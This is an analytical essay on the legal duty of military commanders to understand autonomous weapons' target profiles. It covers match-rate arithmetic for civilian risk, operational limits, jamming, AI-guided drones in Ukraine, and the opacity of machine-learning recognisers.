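Article 36 holds that a commander must know everything that will trigger the weapon, intended or not, but needn't know the sensor values, and the mines support both points. A commander who knows only the mine's threshold of 150 kilograms could easily conclude that children are safe. He would be better informed if he knew that a skipping child can set it off, even if he had never heard the threshold.

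Telling a commander that a weapon "targets armoured vehicles" can mislead him even if armoured vehicles do set it off, because he will naturally assume that other things don't. Suppose the weapon reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine, but the test team tried it only on armoured vehicles. The trials would all support the description without revealing that the weapon also attacks buses.

Article 36 uses much the same case to argue that testers have to deliberately look for false matches and report them. It also says that a commander who destroyed civilian vehicles could hardly defend himself by saying he hadn't known they fitted the profile. It suggests a legal duty on users to understand their weapons' target profiles, including which objects fit a profile but aren't military objectives.

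Even with a complete list of those objects, the commander would need to know how often each one triggers the weapon, because an object that fits the profile once in a thousand encounters matters much less than one that nearly always fits it.

### Four military vehicles and sixteen civilian ones

In an invented example, a munition with a single warhead searches an area containing 4 military and 16 civilian vehicles. It meets them at random, checks each one afresh at every encounter, and strikes the first that fits its profile. The match rate of a kind of vehicle is the share of encounters in which it fits. The chance that the munition strikes a civilian vehicle is

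(C × c) / (C × c + M × m)

where C and M are the numbers of civilian and military vehicles, and c and m are their match rates. Encounters without a match drop out of the formula because the munition simply flies on. What remains is the civilian share of all matches.

If both kinds of vehicle match 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 14.4 / (14.4 + 3.6), or 80 per cent. That is just the civilian share of the traffic, so the munition does no better than if it picked a vehicle blindly, even though its makers could truthfully advertise that it detects 90 per cent of military vehicles. If civilian vehicles match only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 3.6), or about 18 per cent. (If the munition met each vehicle only once, it would be about 16 per cent.)

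| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military match rate | Civilian match rate | Chance of striking a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 90% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 | 16 | 90% | 5% | 47% |
| 0 | 16 | – | 5% | 100%, if it strikes anything |
| 4 | 16 | 60% | 1% | 6% |

In the third row, three of the four military vehicles have driven away, and the same munition is now almost as likely to strike a civilian vehicle as a military one. In the fourth, all of them have left, so only false matches remain. The narrower profile in the last row greatly reduces the risk to civilians, but it fails to match a military vehicle in 40 per cent of encounters, so a buyer might well reject it.

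The commander needs four numbers for this calculation. The match rates come from the people who tested the munition, and the numbers of vehicles come from reconnaissance. He doesn't have to do any engineering to get them, and an engineer who knew the design perfectly but knew nothing about the traffic couldn't do the calculation.

Article 36 also points out that when a weapon strikes only once, civilian vehicles that fit the target profile both increase the expected civilian harm and reduce the chance of hitting anything military. A commander judging proportionality therefore has to lower his estimate of the military advantage as well as raise his estimate of the harm.

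The formula doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Sari has collected the standards of certainty in several national military manuals. Norway permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The Norwegian standard would allow an 18 per cent chance of error and, barely, a 47 per cent chance. It is hard to say whether 82 per cent confidence amounts to reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk from misidentifying the target. The standards also concern particular targets, so they apply only roughly to a munition that hasn't found one yet. Still, a commander couldn't apply any of them without some idea of the match rates.

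A single figure for accuracy can't replace the two match rates. In 2003 Russia told other states that the fuzes of modern anti-vehicle mines can classify an object "with a probability exceeding 0.95". Suppose a fuze classified both vehicles and people correctly exactly 95 per cent of the time, and that 99 of every 100 passers-by were on foot. If the mine went off, the chance that a person on foot had triggered it would be about 84 per cent.

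Even the right match rates can mislead if they average over vehicles that the weapon reacts to differently. The munition's 5 per cent for civilian vehicles might come from trials in which it never reacted to cars but reacted to lorries half the time, with lorries making up a tenth of the civilian traffic. On a road where all 16 civilian vehicles are lorries, the chance of striking one would be 69 per cent. The testers could have reported lorries separately, but they would first have had to suspect that lorries were different, which probably required some knowledge of the sensor.

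### Objects that nobody listed

Suppose that careful testers have given a commander a list of match rates for tanks, troop carriers, lorries and cars. The road he wants to search runs past a diesel generator outside a clinic and, further along, a burning wreck. Neither the generator nor the wreck is on his list. If he assumes that the weapon will ignore unlisted objects, he may send a munition into the clinic. If he assumes that it will mistake them all for targets, he can't use it anywhere, because every place is full of untested objects.

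A commander who knows that the sensor detects heat can suspect that the weapon may mistake the generator and the wreck for targets, and worry less about a stack of empty oil drums.

Human Rights Watch reported questions about whether the FFV-028, a magnetic mine held by Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, might explode when someone swept it with a mine detector. A list of vehicles to test the mine against would probably not include a mine detector, but anyone who knew that the fuze reacts to changes in a magnetic field might have thought of it.

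A rough idea of the mechanism can mislead too. The American M87A1 Volcano is another magnetic mine, and the US manual warns that it may detonate when someone moves it, because it may sense a change in its orientation. A soldier who had heard only that it detects metal might think it safe to turn over with his bare hands. Similarly, a commander who knew that a munition detects heat, but not that it also requires a certain shape, might worry needlessly about the burning wreck.

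Reasoning from the mechanism also gives the commander only a suspicion, not a match rate, so he can't put the generator into the formula. He can ask the testers about it, keep the search area away from the clinic, or use a different weapon. If his suspicion is wrong, he loses an opportunity, but wrongly deciding that an object is safe could kill the people near it. So it seems sensible to let commanders add objects to the list of false matches by reasoning from the mechanism, but to require a test before anyone removes one.

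Functional understanding has to include some mechanism. No list can cover everything on a battlefield, so the user also needs a rule that extends to new objects. For the anti-vehicle mine, the rule might be that the mine reacts to a hard enough push on the plate, including a brief one from somebody landing on it. For the munition, the rule might be that the munition reacts to a hot area roughly the size and shape of an engine. Such a rule names the physical quantity the sensor measures and the pattern that counts as a match. It doesn't include the material of the spring, the make of the infrared detector or the code.

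A fact about the design belongs in functional understanding if it would change what the commander expects the weapon to do to an object he might plausibly meet. Almost everywhere, this includes the fact that the sensor detects heat. It usually doesn't include the exact temperature threshold, but it might if an important object is close to it, such as a generator that runs slightly cooler than a tank engine.

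This test counts some facts about how the weapon works as functional understanding. Article 36's view is compatible with that. It requires commanders to understand the practical implications of the profile, and a commander can hardly understand the implications for a generator without knowing that heat matters. A specialist on the commander's staff could do the reasoning, but the commander would need to know enough to ask. The approach also works only if somebody can state the rule, which may be impossible when the weapon learned its profile from data.

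### When the intended target is a person

Even a perfect understanding of the target profile may be of little use when the targets are people. In *Targeting people*, a November 2019 note for Article 36, the lawyer Maya Brehm describes how a weapon might detect people by contours, features or gestures, which she calls "proxy indicators". These could distinguish a person from a lamp post, but the legality of attacking that person depends on whether they belong to the armed forces, are taking a direct part in hostilities, or are trying to surrender. Brehm doubts that anyone can turn these categories into calculations on sensor data. She argues that detecting a firearm wouldn't be enough, even combined with clothing, height, gestures and location.

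A tank's heat comes from something that makes it a tank, and it will still be a tank in an hour. But a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected at once, and may look much the same to a sensor as before. In the formula, civilians and protected soldiers might therefore have nearly the same match rate as the people the commander means to attack. If so, each group's share of the matches will be roughly its share of the people present, however well the commander understands the profile.

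A commander could still reduce the risk by keeping civilians out of the area. Existing rules for some landmines require fences and guards around the minefield, and this works even if the mines can't tell people apart. Brehm objects that people inside such a zone may have to show that they aren't targets, although the law presumes that a person is protected in cases of doubt. Keeping civilians out also doesn't protect a soldier who surrenders inside the zone. The organization Article 36 proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC recommends a similar prohibition on those designed or used to target humans directly.

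### "Do not fire if an ambulance is near"

Some participants in the debate hope to deal with false matches by adding a second profile for things the weapon must avoid. The weapon would strike whatever fits the target profile unless something nearby fits the profile of, say, an ambulance. Minor is sceptical and describes this in the podcast as a technical fix that countries turn to instead of confronting the problem.

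A profile of a protected object is also an approximation. It can match something that isn't protected, so that the weapon holds its fire and the commander may not get the military effect he planned on. It can also fail to match a real ambulance. Article 36 points out that armies and aid workers use many types of vehicle as ambulances, and that their markings aren't equally visible in all conditions. It also worries about what would happen to the red cross and red crescent if it became known that they could automatically stop certain weapons, which would give an enemy a reason to paint them on tanks.

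A user who relies on the second profile needs to know how often it misses. Suppose that an armoured ambulance fits the target profile in 90 per cent of encounters, and that the weapon recognises 80 per cent of ambulances as protected. If the two are independent, the weapon will treat an ambulance as a target in 18 per cent of encounters. They may not be independent, because an ambulance covered in mud and seen from the side could look more like a troop carrier and be harder to recognise as an ambulance. The user should ask what sort of ambulances the testers used. If they were all clean and clearly marked, the 80 per cent figure is of little use for predicting how often the weapon will recognise other ambulances.

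The user must also know what the designers meant by "near". If the weapon looks for ambulances within 20 metres of the target but its fragments can kill at 50, an ambulance 30 metres away gets no protection. A closer ambulance is also unprotected if a wall hides it from the sensor.

Recognising ambulances also does not protect most civilians. In the first version of the vehicle example, where everything matches 90 per cent of the time, suppose that one of the 16 civilian vehicles is an ambulance and that the weapon always recognises it. The chance of striking a civilian vehicle drops from 80 to 79 per cent. The other 15 vehicles carry no emblem and have no distinctive appearance. The law doesn't require them to be identifiable as civilian, because in case of doubt an attacker must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. A weapon that spares only what it recognises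 as protected reverses this presumption, and Article 36 fears that civilians would have to identify themselves.

Article 36 is more favourable to a ship's missile defence system that stops firing when the radar signature of an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The system has few kinds of protected object to recognise in that setting, and they appear in fairly predictable ways. Article 36 still doesn't want navies to treat this feature as a reason to run the system continuously or supervise it less.

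For other cases it suggests that users shouldn't count on such profiles when they estimate civilian harm. As a forecast, this seems too pessimistic if good tests have shown that the profile works, and a commander choosing between two otherwise identical munitions should take the one that recognises ambulances. But Article 36 is concerned that a more optimistic forecast might lead commanders to launch the weapon in places where they would otherwise have held back, and the additional attacks could harm more civilians than the profile saves. Its rule is also easier to apply, since a commander can assume that the weapon won't recognise any ambulances and doesn't need to know how often it fails to.

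## Knowing how the weapon will act in a particular place

The munition in the earlier example matched 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encountered. Testers would have measured that figure on particular vehicles, at a certain height and in certain weather, and it may not hold in other conditions. Even where it does hold, the danger to civilians depends on how many of them the weapon encounters, which varies with the place and the limits the commander sets.

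Suppose that a version with many warheads watches a road where 10 civilian vehicles pass each hour. It checks each vehicle once, and nobody has capped the number of strikes. It will make 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false matches an hour on average. If the vehicles arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one false match in T hours is

1 − exp(−0.5T)

where exp(−0.5T), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −0.5T, is the chance of none. For half an hour, the result is about 22 per cent. For six hours it is 95 per cent, with the same weapon, profile and road.

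### Hours, roads and strikes

A commander can limit how long a weapon operates with a timer, a self-destruct mechanism or the amount of fuel, but needs to know which part of the flight the limit covers. Article 36 points out that a weapon may search for targets during only part of its operation, so a munition could fly for two hours and search only in the last ten minutes. If it searches the whole way, it also checks every vehicle along its route.

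A parked lorry makes the calculation harder. If the munition circles over it every two minutes, and each look has an independent 5 per cent chance of a match, the chance of a match within half an hour is 54 per cent. But a second look at the same lorry in the same light would probably give much the same result as the first, so the true figure should lie between 5 and 54 per cent. The user has to find out whether the testers measured the match rate per vehicle or per look.

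A search box on a map, or the choice of a short-range weapon, usually limits the area. Adding a second road with the same traffic raises the half-hour figure from 22 to 39 per cent if the weapon can watch both roads at once. A single munition can't do that, so a larger area mostly adds to the variety of things it may encounter, such as a bus depot or a clinic with a generator on the second road. The commander therefore needs to know what is in the whole box, including the parts where he doesn't expect to find a target.

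How much a cap on strikes protects civilians depends on how many military vehicles pass. Suppose that 2 military vehicles also pass each hour and match 90 per cent of the time, which gives 1.8 true matches an hour against 0.5 false ones. If the commander allows one strike in six hours, the weapon will almost certainly use it, and the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is 0.5 / 2.3, or about 22 per cent, compared with a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one without the cap. If no military vehicles come, the chance is still 95 per cent with the cap, but the weapon hits at most one civilian vehicle instead of about three.

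The cap has to cover everything launched together, since ten munitions with one warhead each amount to ten permitted strikes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most such weapons, has a similar limit. The ICRC notes that to be exempt, a munition must, among other conditions, contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. The number of strikes should also be kept low because the first one changes the scene. Ambulances and neighbours' cars may arrive at the burning wreck within minutes, so a commander who counted the traffic beforehand knows less about what the second strike will hit. The commander also needs to know the size of each warhead, because a large one harms people around the target as well.

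### Who else is on the road

Traffic that averages 10 civilian vehicles an hour may be much lighter at night and much heavier on market mornings. If people start to flee a nearby town and traffic rises to 120 civilian vehicles an hour, the weapon meets 60 of them in half an hour, as many as in six hours of ordinary traffic, so the chance of a false match is 95 per cent in both cases.

The commander needs to know when civilians use the road, what could suddenly make them travel on it, and how old this information is. The ICRC wants attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The main things the commander can set are the hour of the launch and the delay between the last check of the road and the start of the weapon's search. The commander could also have an observer watch the road and launch only when it is clear of civilians.

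A commander can try to control the traffic with roadblocks, warnings or the fences that existing rules require around some minefields. Article 36 notes that fences decay and that the soldiers who guard them sometimes have to flee, while the weapon goes on working. A commander who relies on a roadblock should therefore know whether the weapon will stop if the roadblock fails.

### Heat, weather and hills

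Heat images are especially sensitive to conditions. A lorry that has stood in the sun may look hotter than a tank that has stood in the shade, and around dawn and dusk a vehicle can be so close to the temperature of the ground that it almost disappears. Rain and fog weaken the signal. If bad weather triples the civilian match rate to 15 per cent, the chance of a false match in half an hour rises from 22 to about 53 per cent. Bad weather could instead make the weapon miss more vehicles of every kind, and the commander can't tell which will happen just from knowing that it is raining. He needs results from tests in similar weather, or at least needs to know that there are none.

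The commander's simplest control is to wait. On some weapons he might also be able to require a closer match, but the weapon would then miss more real targets.

Terrain affects both what the sensor can detect and where the weapon flies. Trees may hide the gun that distinguishes a tank, and a munition coming over a ridge may have only a moment to examine a vehicle. A user who knows the angles from which the weapon recognises objects well can choose its height and direction of approach accordingly. He also needs to know how much room the weapon needs for its final dive. Too little room was the fatal problem when the Molniya drone struck an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia.

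### An enemy who interferes

The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to deceive, jam or hack them. A decoy can be as simple as a heater in a metal frame. Striking one usually only wastes a warhead, but it may also damage a house if the decoy is next to one. The commander needs to know what cheap objects would fit the weapon's target profile and whether the enemy has begun to use them. No setting on the weapon eliminates the risk from decoys, but a cap on the number of strikes limits the damage, and a weapon that also checks shape or movement is harder to fool.

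The user has to know something about how the weapon works to judge how jamming will affect it. The ICRC draws a comparison with ordinary guided munitions. The user of such a munition has to know whether the munition steers by satellite signals or by laser, because false satellite signals can mislead the first kind and smoke can block the laser. The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon must likewise understand what kind of sensors it has, how they work and how the weapon reacts to countermeasures. Knowing these things still counts as functional understanding.

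Jamming can also disable the weapon's limits, because a search box only works if the weapon knows its own position. If a drone loses its satellite signal and its position error grows by 1 per cent of the distance flown, its estimated position will be wrong by 2 kilometres after 200 kilometres. It could then be over the next village while its computer still places it inside the box. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that an error during an autonomous flight of 200 kilometres could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops. The user should know how the weapon finds its position without satellites, and whether it stops searching when its position becomes uncertain.

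Enemies also jam the link to the operator. Suppose the operator catches four out of five false matches in time, which cuts the risk in a half-hour search from 22 to about 5 per cent. If the link fails and the weapon searches for half an hour without him, the risk is 22 per cent again. Links are most likely to fail near enemy forces, where the commander also wants to use the weapon. He therefore has to know in advance whether the weapon will continue, return, circle or destroy itself when it loses contact, and choose among these if he can.

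States dealt with a version of this problem in 1907, when they agreed that drifting naval mines must become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them. The ICRC wants a similar rule for autonomous weapons that a user can't monitor and switch off, requiring a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them and a backup that deactivates them. Many Ukrainian designers, by contrast, want software to take over so that the drone can carry on after jamming cuts the link, according to UNN. That is militarily sensible, but it means the commander has to judge the attack as if no operator were watching.

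Other automated systems nearby can cause trouble even if each works as designed. Two munitions may chase the same vehicle, or one may dive on a wreck that another has just set on fire. A friendly air-defence system may treat a returning drone as an attacker and shoot it down, as Patriot batteries did to allied aircraft in 2003. The user needs to know what else is active in the area and how it will react to his weapon, and he can use the systems in different places or at different times to keep them apart.

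Swarms of coordinating drones are harder to predict, because the group may behave in ways that no single drone does. The ICRC doubts that a commander who had to rely on probability distributions could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm. But gunners rely on probability distributions whenever they consult firing tables, so that alone isn't a sufficient objection. The commander needs a distribution that has been measured for the swarm, and measured again for each size of swarm and each kind of place.

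### What limits can make up for

Tighter limits can compensate for a cruder profile, because the formula depends only on the product of traffic, match rate and time. Suppose the commander will accept a 5 per cent chance of any false match. (The figure is arbitrary, and the law doesn't set one.) The longest search he can allow is then:

| Civilian match rate | 10 civilian vehicles an hour | 1 civilian vehicle an hour |
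|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1% | 31 minutes | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 5 hours | 51 hours |

A weapon that reacts to nearly every engine is practically useless on a road with any civilian traffic, but it might be acceptable in a desert or inside a closed military zone. Even a very good profile can be used only for a limited time, because the chance of a false match grows the longer it is used. In the table, the 1 per cent profile used for six hours on the busier road has a 45 per cent chance of a false match, about twice that of the 5 per cent profile used for half an hour.

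The table makes short searches look slightly better than they are, because a shorter search is also less likely to find a target. If one military vehicle passes each hour and matches 90 per cent of the time, the weapon makes on average 9 true matches for every 5 false ones, however long it searches. A commander who repeatedly launches it for six minutes and brings it back gets the same proportion as one who leaves it running all day, so the short searches help only if he learns something about the road between launches.

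Limits are more useful when they reflect knowledge of where the targets will be. If reconnaissance shows that four military vehicles will reach a crossroads within a particular six minutes, the weapon will on average make 3.6 true matches and 0.05 false ones in that time, a ratio of 72 to 1. The improvement comes entirely from knowing when the convoy will arrive, since the profile is as crude as before.

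Limiting when and where the weapon operates doesn't help much if civilians and targets use the same road at the same hours and the commander can't tell when the targets will come. A cap on strikes limits the number of mistakes but doesn't change the proportion of false matches. In this situation, the commander needs a better target profile, an operator who can check each target, or a different weapon.

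The ICRC wants a stricter rule. It regards activating a weapon against troop carriers as indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and it wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. Article 36 suggests that where civilian and military objects are intermingled, a treaty should either prohibit the use of weapons whose profiles fit both or require measures to keep civilians out. Such a rule would be much easier to apply than a table of probabilities, and it wouldn't depend on match rates that may be wrong. It would also rule out some attacks that probably endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same convoy. Whether the stricter rule is better depends a good deal on how far a commander can trust the match rates in a place where nobody measured them.

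### Recognition in unfamiliar places

Recent research on drone imagery suggests that a commander should be careful. For *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a program to find vehicles in infrared images from drones. The training images came from three collections, and by far the largest had 23,529 images taken from heights of 80 to 120 metres. The researchers then tested the program on new images from those three collections and on two collections that were not used in training.

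Mean average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the vehicles, makes fewer false detections and outlines each vehicle more accurately. By this measure, the program scored 63.3 on the familiar collections, 50.8 on Kust4K, an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on VTUAV, which was collected by drones flying at only 5 to 20 metres.

Some of the fall may be because the new images are harder. But when the researchers added real infrared images from the two new collections to the training data, the scores on those collections rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity seems to explain much of the fall. Even ordinary photographs from the new collections, converted to grey, improved each score by about 8 points. The researchers take this to mean that viewpoint, object size and background account for part of the problem, as well as heat.

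A commander can't put these scores into the formula, because they are not match rates and the program only had to find vehicles, not tell military ones from civilian ones. The scores are more useful as a lesson about testing. Adding the extra infrared images doubled the program's score on VTUAV but raised its score on the three familiar collections only from 63.3 to 63.8. Someone who tested only on familiar images could hardly have told which version was ready for the new place.

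For false detections, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports a much larger change, though in programs that look for drones rather than vehicles. On one collection of images, 3 per cent of detections were false when the program had trained on images from that collection, and 76 per cent were false when it had trained on a different collection. The study also found recording and labelling faults in some of the imagery, which may explain part of such differences.

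The same study describes failures caused by the camera. Many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically, and after an adjustment the program sometimes stopped detecting a target it had detected before. A fire or flare in the picture might plausibly cause such an adjustment on a battlefield. If so, a munition that recognises ambulances on the test range might not recognise one beside a burning vehicle.

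These are research programs, and arms makers may have better imagery and get better results. They rarely publish comparable scores, so outsiders can't check. Still, a buyer has good reason to ask for results from the place where they plan to use the weapon, or somewhere very similar.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The public evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns whether drones hit their targets. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies took part in a trial with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products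 for purchase.

This was the first large trial in Ukraine to test several makers' drones in the same scenario with clear criteria, which is an advance on makers' own claims. But three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate, since a drone that hits only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The pass mark measures success against the right vehicle, so a commander can't learn from it how often the drone would attack a tractor, or what it would do in fog.

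*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, on the news site Censor.NET, reports the ministry's claim that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. The ministry also says that a human decides on the drones' use. In many of these strikes, a pilot may have chosen the target and left only the final approach to the software, so the figure doesn't show how often the software made that choice.

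The Hornet drone appears to go further. Teslova, relaying the BBC, reported in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) that Ukrainian forces launch these drones towards a rough area and the software then finds and tracks targets. Nick Brown, of the defence-intelligence company Janes, said that Ukrainian forces can launch hundreds at an area more than 100 miles away, and that the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment from this war.

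That is probably as good a match between training and use as any army has had. But it mainly affects how well the drones recognise Russian equipment, and a commander also needs to know how they react to civilian lorries on the same supply routes. Any count of the traffic would also be more than an hour and a half old when the search began, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need that long to cover 100 miles.

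Users in Ukraine also have to deal with many different products. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) gives the ministry's count of more than 200 companies making AI drones and 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace for military units. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian firms favour small models trained on small datasets and sell them as modules that fit anything from a small drone to a gun turret on a ground vehicle.

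A small model is quick to retrain when the enemy changes something, but Eker and colleagues' low-altitude results suggest that moving one between platforms can be dangerous. A unit that has used a module on a high-flying drone for months may know very little about how the same module will behave on a turret two metres above the ground.

### When the briefing goes out of date

A commander's knowledge of a weapon can become false without anyone telling him. A software update may improve the weapon's average performance but make it worse in his sector. Eker and colleagues came across an example when they tried to prepare their program for the new places by adding artificial infrared images from several image generators to its training data. One generator sometimes shifted the vehicles, so the labels no longer lined up with them. Training on its images lowered the scores on both unfamiliar collections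 by 4.5 points. On the familiar collections, no set of artificial images lowered the score by more than 0.4 points, so repeating the old test would have shown little sign of the problem.

New enemy tactics can have the same effect even if nobody has modified the weapon. The Ukrainian defence ministry says its mid-range drones can tell decoys from real equipment, but that presumably refers to the decoys Russia had used so far. If an enemy starts moving troops in ordinary utility trucks, users will want to add those trucks to the target profile. The ICRC warns that the weapon would then be very likely to react to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

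A new briefing tells users how the weapon now behaves, while a new legal review determines whether the state may use it at all, and under what conditions. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning. Article 36 accepts that users may switch profiles between missions, provided that a review has approved each profile and the commander understands it. It objects to weapons that change their own profiles during use, because any judgement the commander made beforehand would have been about a different profile.

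A change of theatre doesn't modify the weapon, so the ICRC's rule about modifications doesn't obviously cover it. But reviewers assess a weapon for its normal or expected uses, and if they had only deserts in mind, they haven't assessed it for a city. A reasonable set of triggers might be:

| Change | Fresh briefing | Fresh legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the recognition software or target profile | Yes, with new match rates | Yes, if it alters what the weapon selects or its effects |
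| Same software with a new camera or on a new platform | Yes | Yes, unless tests show the same behaviour |
| New decoys, camouflage or enemy vehicles | Yes | Only if the earlier approval depended on the old ones |
| New theatre or season | Yes | Yes, if the earlier review didn't consider such conditions |
| A strike that nobody can explain | Yes, and no further use until then | Yes, if the cause lies in the weapon |

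The first row is the hardest to apply in a war like Ukraine's, where developers can retrain a small model quickly and a full review could take longer than the model stays in service. Reviewers could agree in advance on the kinds of change they will allow and on a set of test images, including recent ones from the front, that every update must pass. An update that met both conditions would need only a briefing. Until the test results arrived, a unit could keep using the version it knew, unless the enemy had already made that version's match rates obsolete.

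## Whether users need to know why a machine-learning weapon reacts as it does

A match rate doesn't show why a weapon reacted to something. An engineer can usually explain the reaction of a mine or a heat-seeking munition in one sentence that also applies to objects nobody tested, but there may be no such explanation for a weapon that learned its target profile from example images.

### From one threshold to millions of weights

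The camera on such a weapon turns the scene into a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The recognition program multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and repeats similar steps until it has a score for each class of object, for example 0.93 for "tank". The developers might set the weapon to strike at any score above 0.9, but they don't choose the weights. During training, the program scores an example image, compares the score with the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the program sorts the training images well.

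The result is still a rule, and usually a fixed one, since the same image gets the same score every time. Anyone with the file can read all the weights, but there may be millions of them, and usually no single weight stands for a gun barrel or a caterpillar track. The 0.9 looks a little like the mine's 150 kilograms, but knowing it doesn't help a commander guess how a fire engine would score.

A recogniser can learn to react to any feature that separates its training examples. Suppose that all 500 training pictures of tanks show them on churned-up ground, and all 500 pictures of lorries show them on tarmac. A recogniser that reacts to guns would sort these pictures perfectly, and so would one that reacts to mud. Holding back some of the pictures for a test wouldn't show the developers which one they had, because those pictures would have the same backgrounds as the rest. The developers might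 find out only when the recogniser mistook a lorry in a ploughed field for a tank.

Ordinary image-recognition programs rely on features that people would ignore. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues showed people and standard programs pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another. People mostly went by the outline, but the programs tended to go by the surface and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

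Article 36 warns that a false match may not resemble the target in any way a person could perceive. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe an extreme case, a printed toy turtle with a carefully altered surface pattern that a standard recogniser classed as a rifle from most angles. They designed the pattern to cause this error, so the turtle is little evidence of how often such errors happen by accident. But nobody could have found this error by asking what else looks like a rifle.

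No one can list everything that would trigger the weapon, either. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all are noise that no camera would record, but the rest are still far too many to test. A mine also meets an endless variety of objects, but its fuze responds only to the force each one puts on the plate.

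### Foreseeing a strike and explaining it

Predictability is how well people can foresee a weapon's behaviour in given conditions, and explainability is how well they can give the reasons for a particular output in terms a person can use. A weapon can have either without the other.

A ship's defence system might use a trained recogniser that has correctly sorted 50,000 recorded radar tracks into missiles and everything else. If tomorrow's tracks are like the recorded ones, the captain can predict very well how the system will behave, even if no engineer can say which features of a track it reacts to. By contrast, engineers can explain every part of a drifting naval mine and, after an explosion, say exactly why it went off, but nobody can predict which ship it will meet.

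Some software explains a recogniser's response to an image by marking the parts that raised its score most. This might help an investigator after a strike, or an operator who has time to look, but it comes too late for a commander who has to decide before launch. The commander could use only a general account, such as "it reacts mainly to tracks and turrets", which is much harder to extract from a recogniser and may be false.

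### The case against opaque weapons

The ICRC argues that a weapon can be so opaque that existing law prohibits it. Besides indiscriminate attacks, customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon falls under that ban unless it can be used lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances. The ICRC reasons that if a weapon's workings prevent the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, he can't direct it at a specific objective and has no real control over its effects. It regards using such a weapon as "tantamount to blind firing". The same opacity can make the legal review ineffective, because the reviewers can't foresee the weapon's behaviour either.

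This seems right about prediction. A commander who has no idea which objects will set off a weapon can't direct it. It is less clear why a weapon he can predict but not explain would be indiscriminate. The captain with the 50,000 radar tracks appears to direct his system at missiles as well as he would if an engineer had written its rule by hand. The ICRC's phrase "understand, predict or explain" leaves open whether failing at only one of the three is enough. The treaty ban the ICRC proposes depends on a weapon's *effects*, which are often easier to explain than its outputs. An engineer could explain why a munition would endanger people near a bus depot without knowing which pixels make it mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

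Article 36 gives a better reason to care about explanations. If nobody can examine the features a recogniser reacts to, it is very hard to predict which situations will produce false matches. Testers of a heat sensor will think to try generators and burning wrecks, but testers of a trained recogniser have no such starting point, so they may try a thousand objects and still miss one that it would mistake for a target. The commander then gets match rates for the objects tested but no rule for predicting how the weapon will react to others. On this view, a weapon should be illegal if its profile is not transparent enough for the commander to understand its implications where he uses the weapon.

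Article 36 also worries about weapons that target people. Training data could lead a recogniser to score people higher because of their race, age or gender, even though no one wrote such a rule or would have agreed to it. An overall match rate would hide this problem. Testers could detect it by reporting match rates separately for each group, but they would first need to suspect which groups were affected.

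The case is strongest against weapons that change their target profile after activation. The ICRC is concerned that such a weapon may apply force in circumstances the user didn't foresee. Article 36 rejects the argument that the weapon remains the same because its legal review approved the capacity to change. It says that accepting this argument would badly erode the purpose of reviews, because what counts as a target is about the most important thing a reviewer could want to know.

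A good trial record isn't enough to make these weapons acceptable, because the profile that passed the trials may not be the one that selects the target. A weapon that can only switch between, say, three profiles might be acceptable, because testers can try all three and the commander can plan for the worst of them. But if a weapon keeps learning from whatever it encounters, its behaviour in the third hour depends on everything it encountered in the first two, and no one could test more than a tiny share of the possible sequences.

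### The case for relying on a tested record

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood doubts that explanations would help users much. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that much of the AI in the others is simple enough to explain easily. For the systems that are opaque, he thinks explainability is mainly useful to the people who design and repair them. It matters far less to those who deploy them, and it could do harm if they conclude that a weapon that comes with explanations is unlikely to make mistakes. He doesn't oppose explainable AI in the military, but he warns against overrating it and considers it more important to get people and machines working well as a team.

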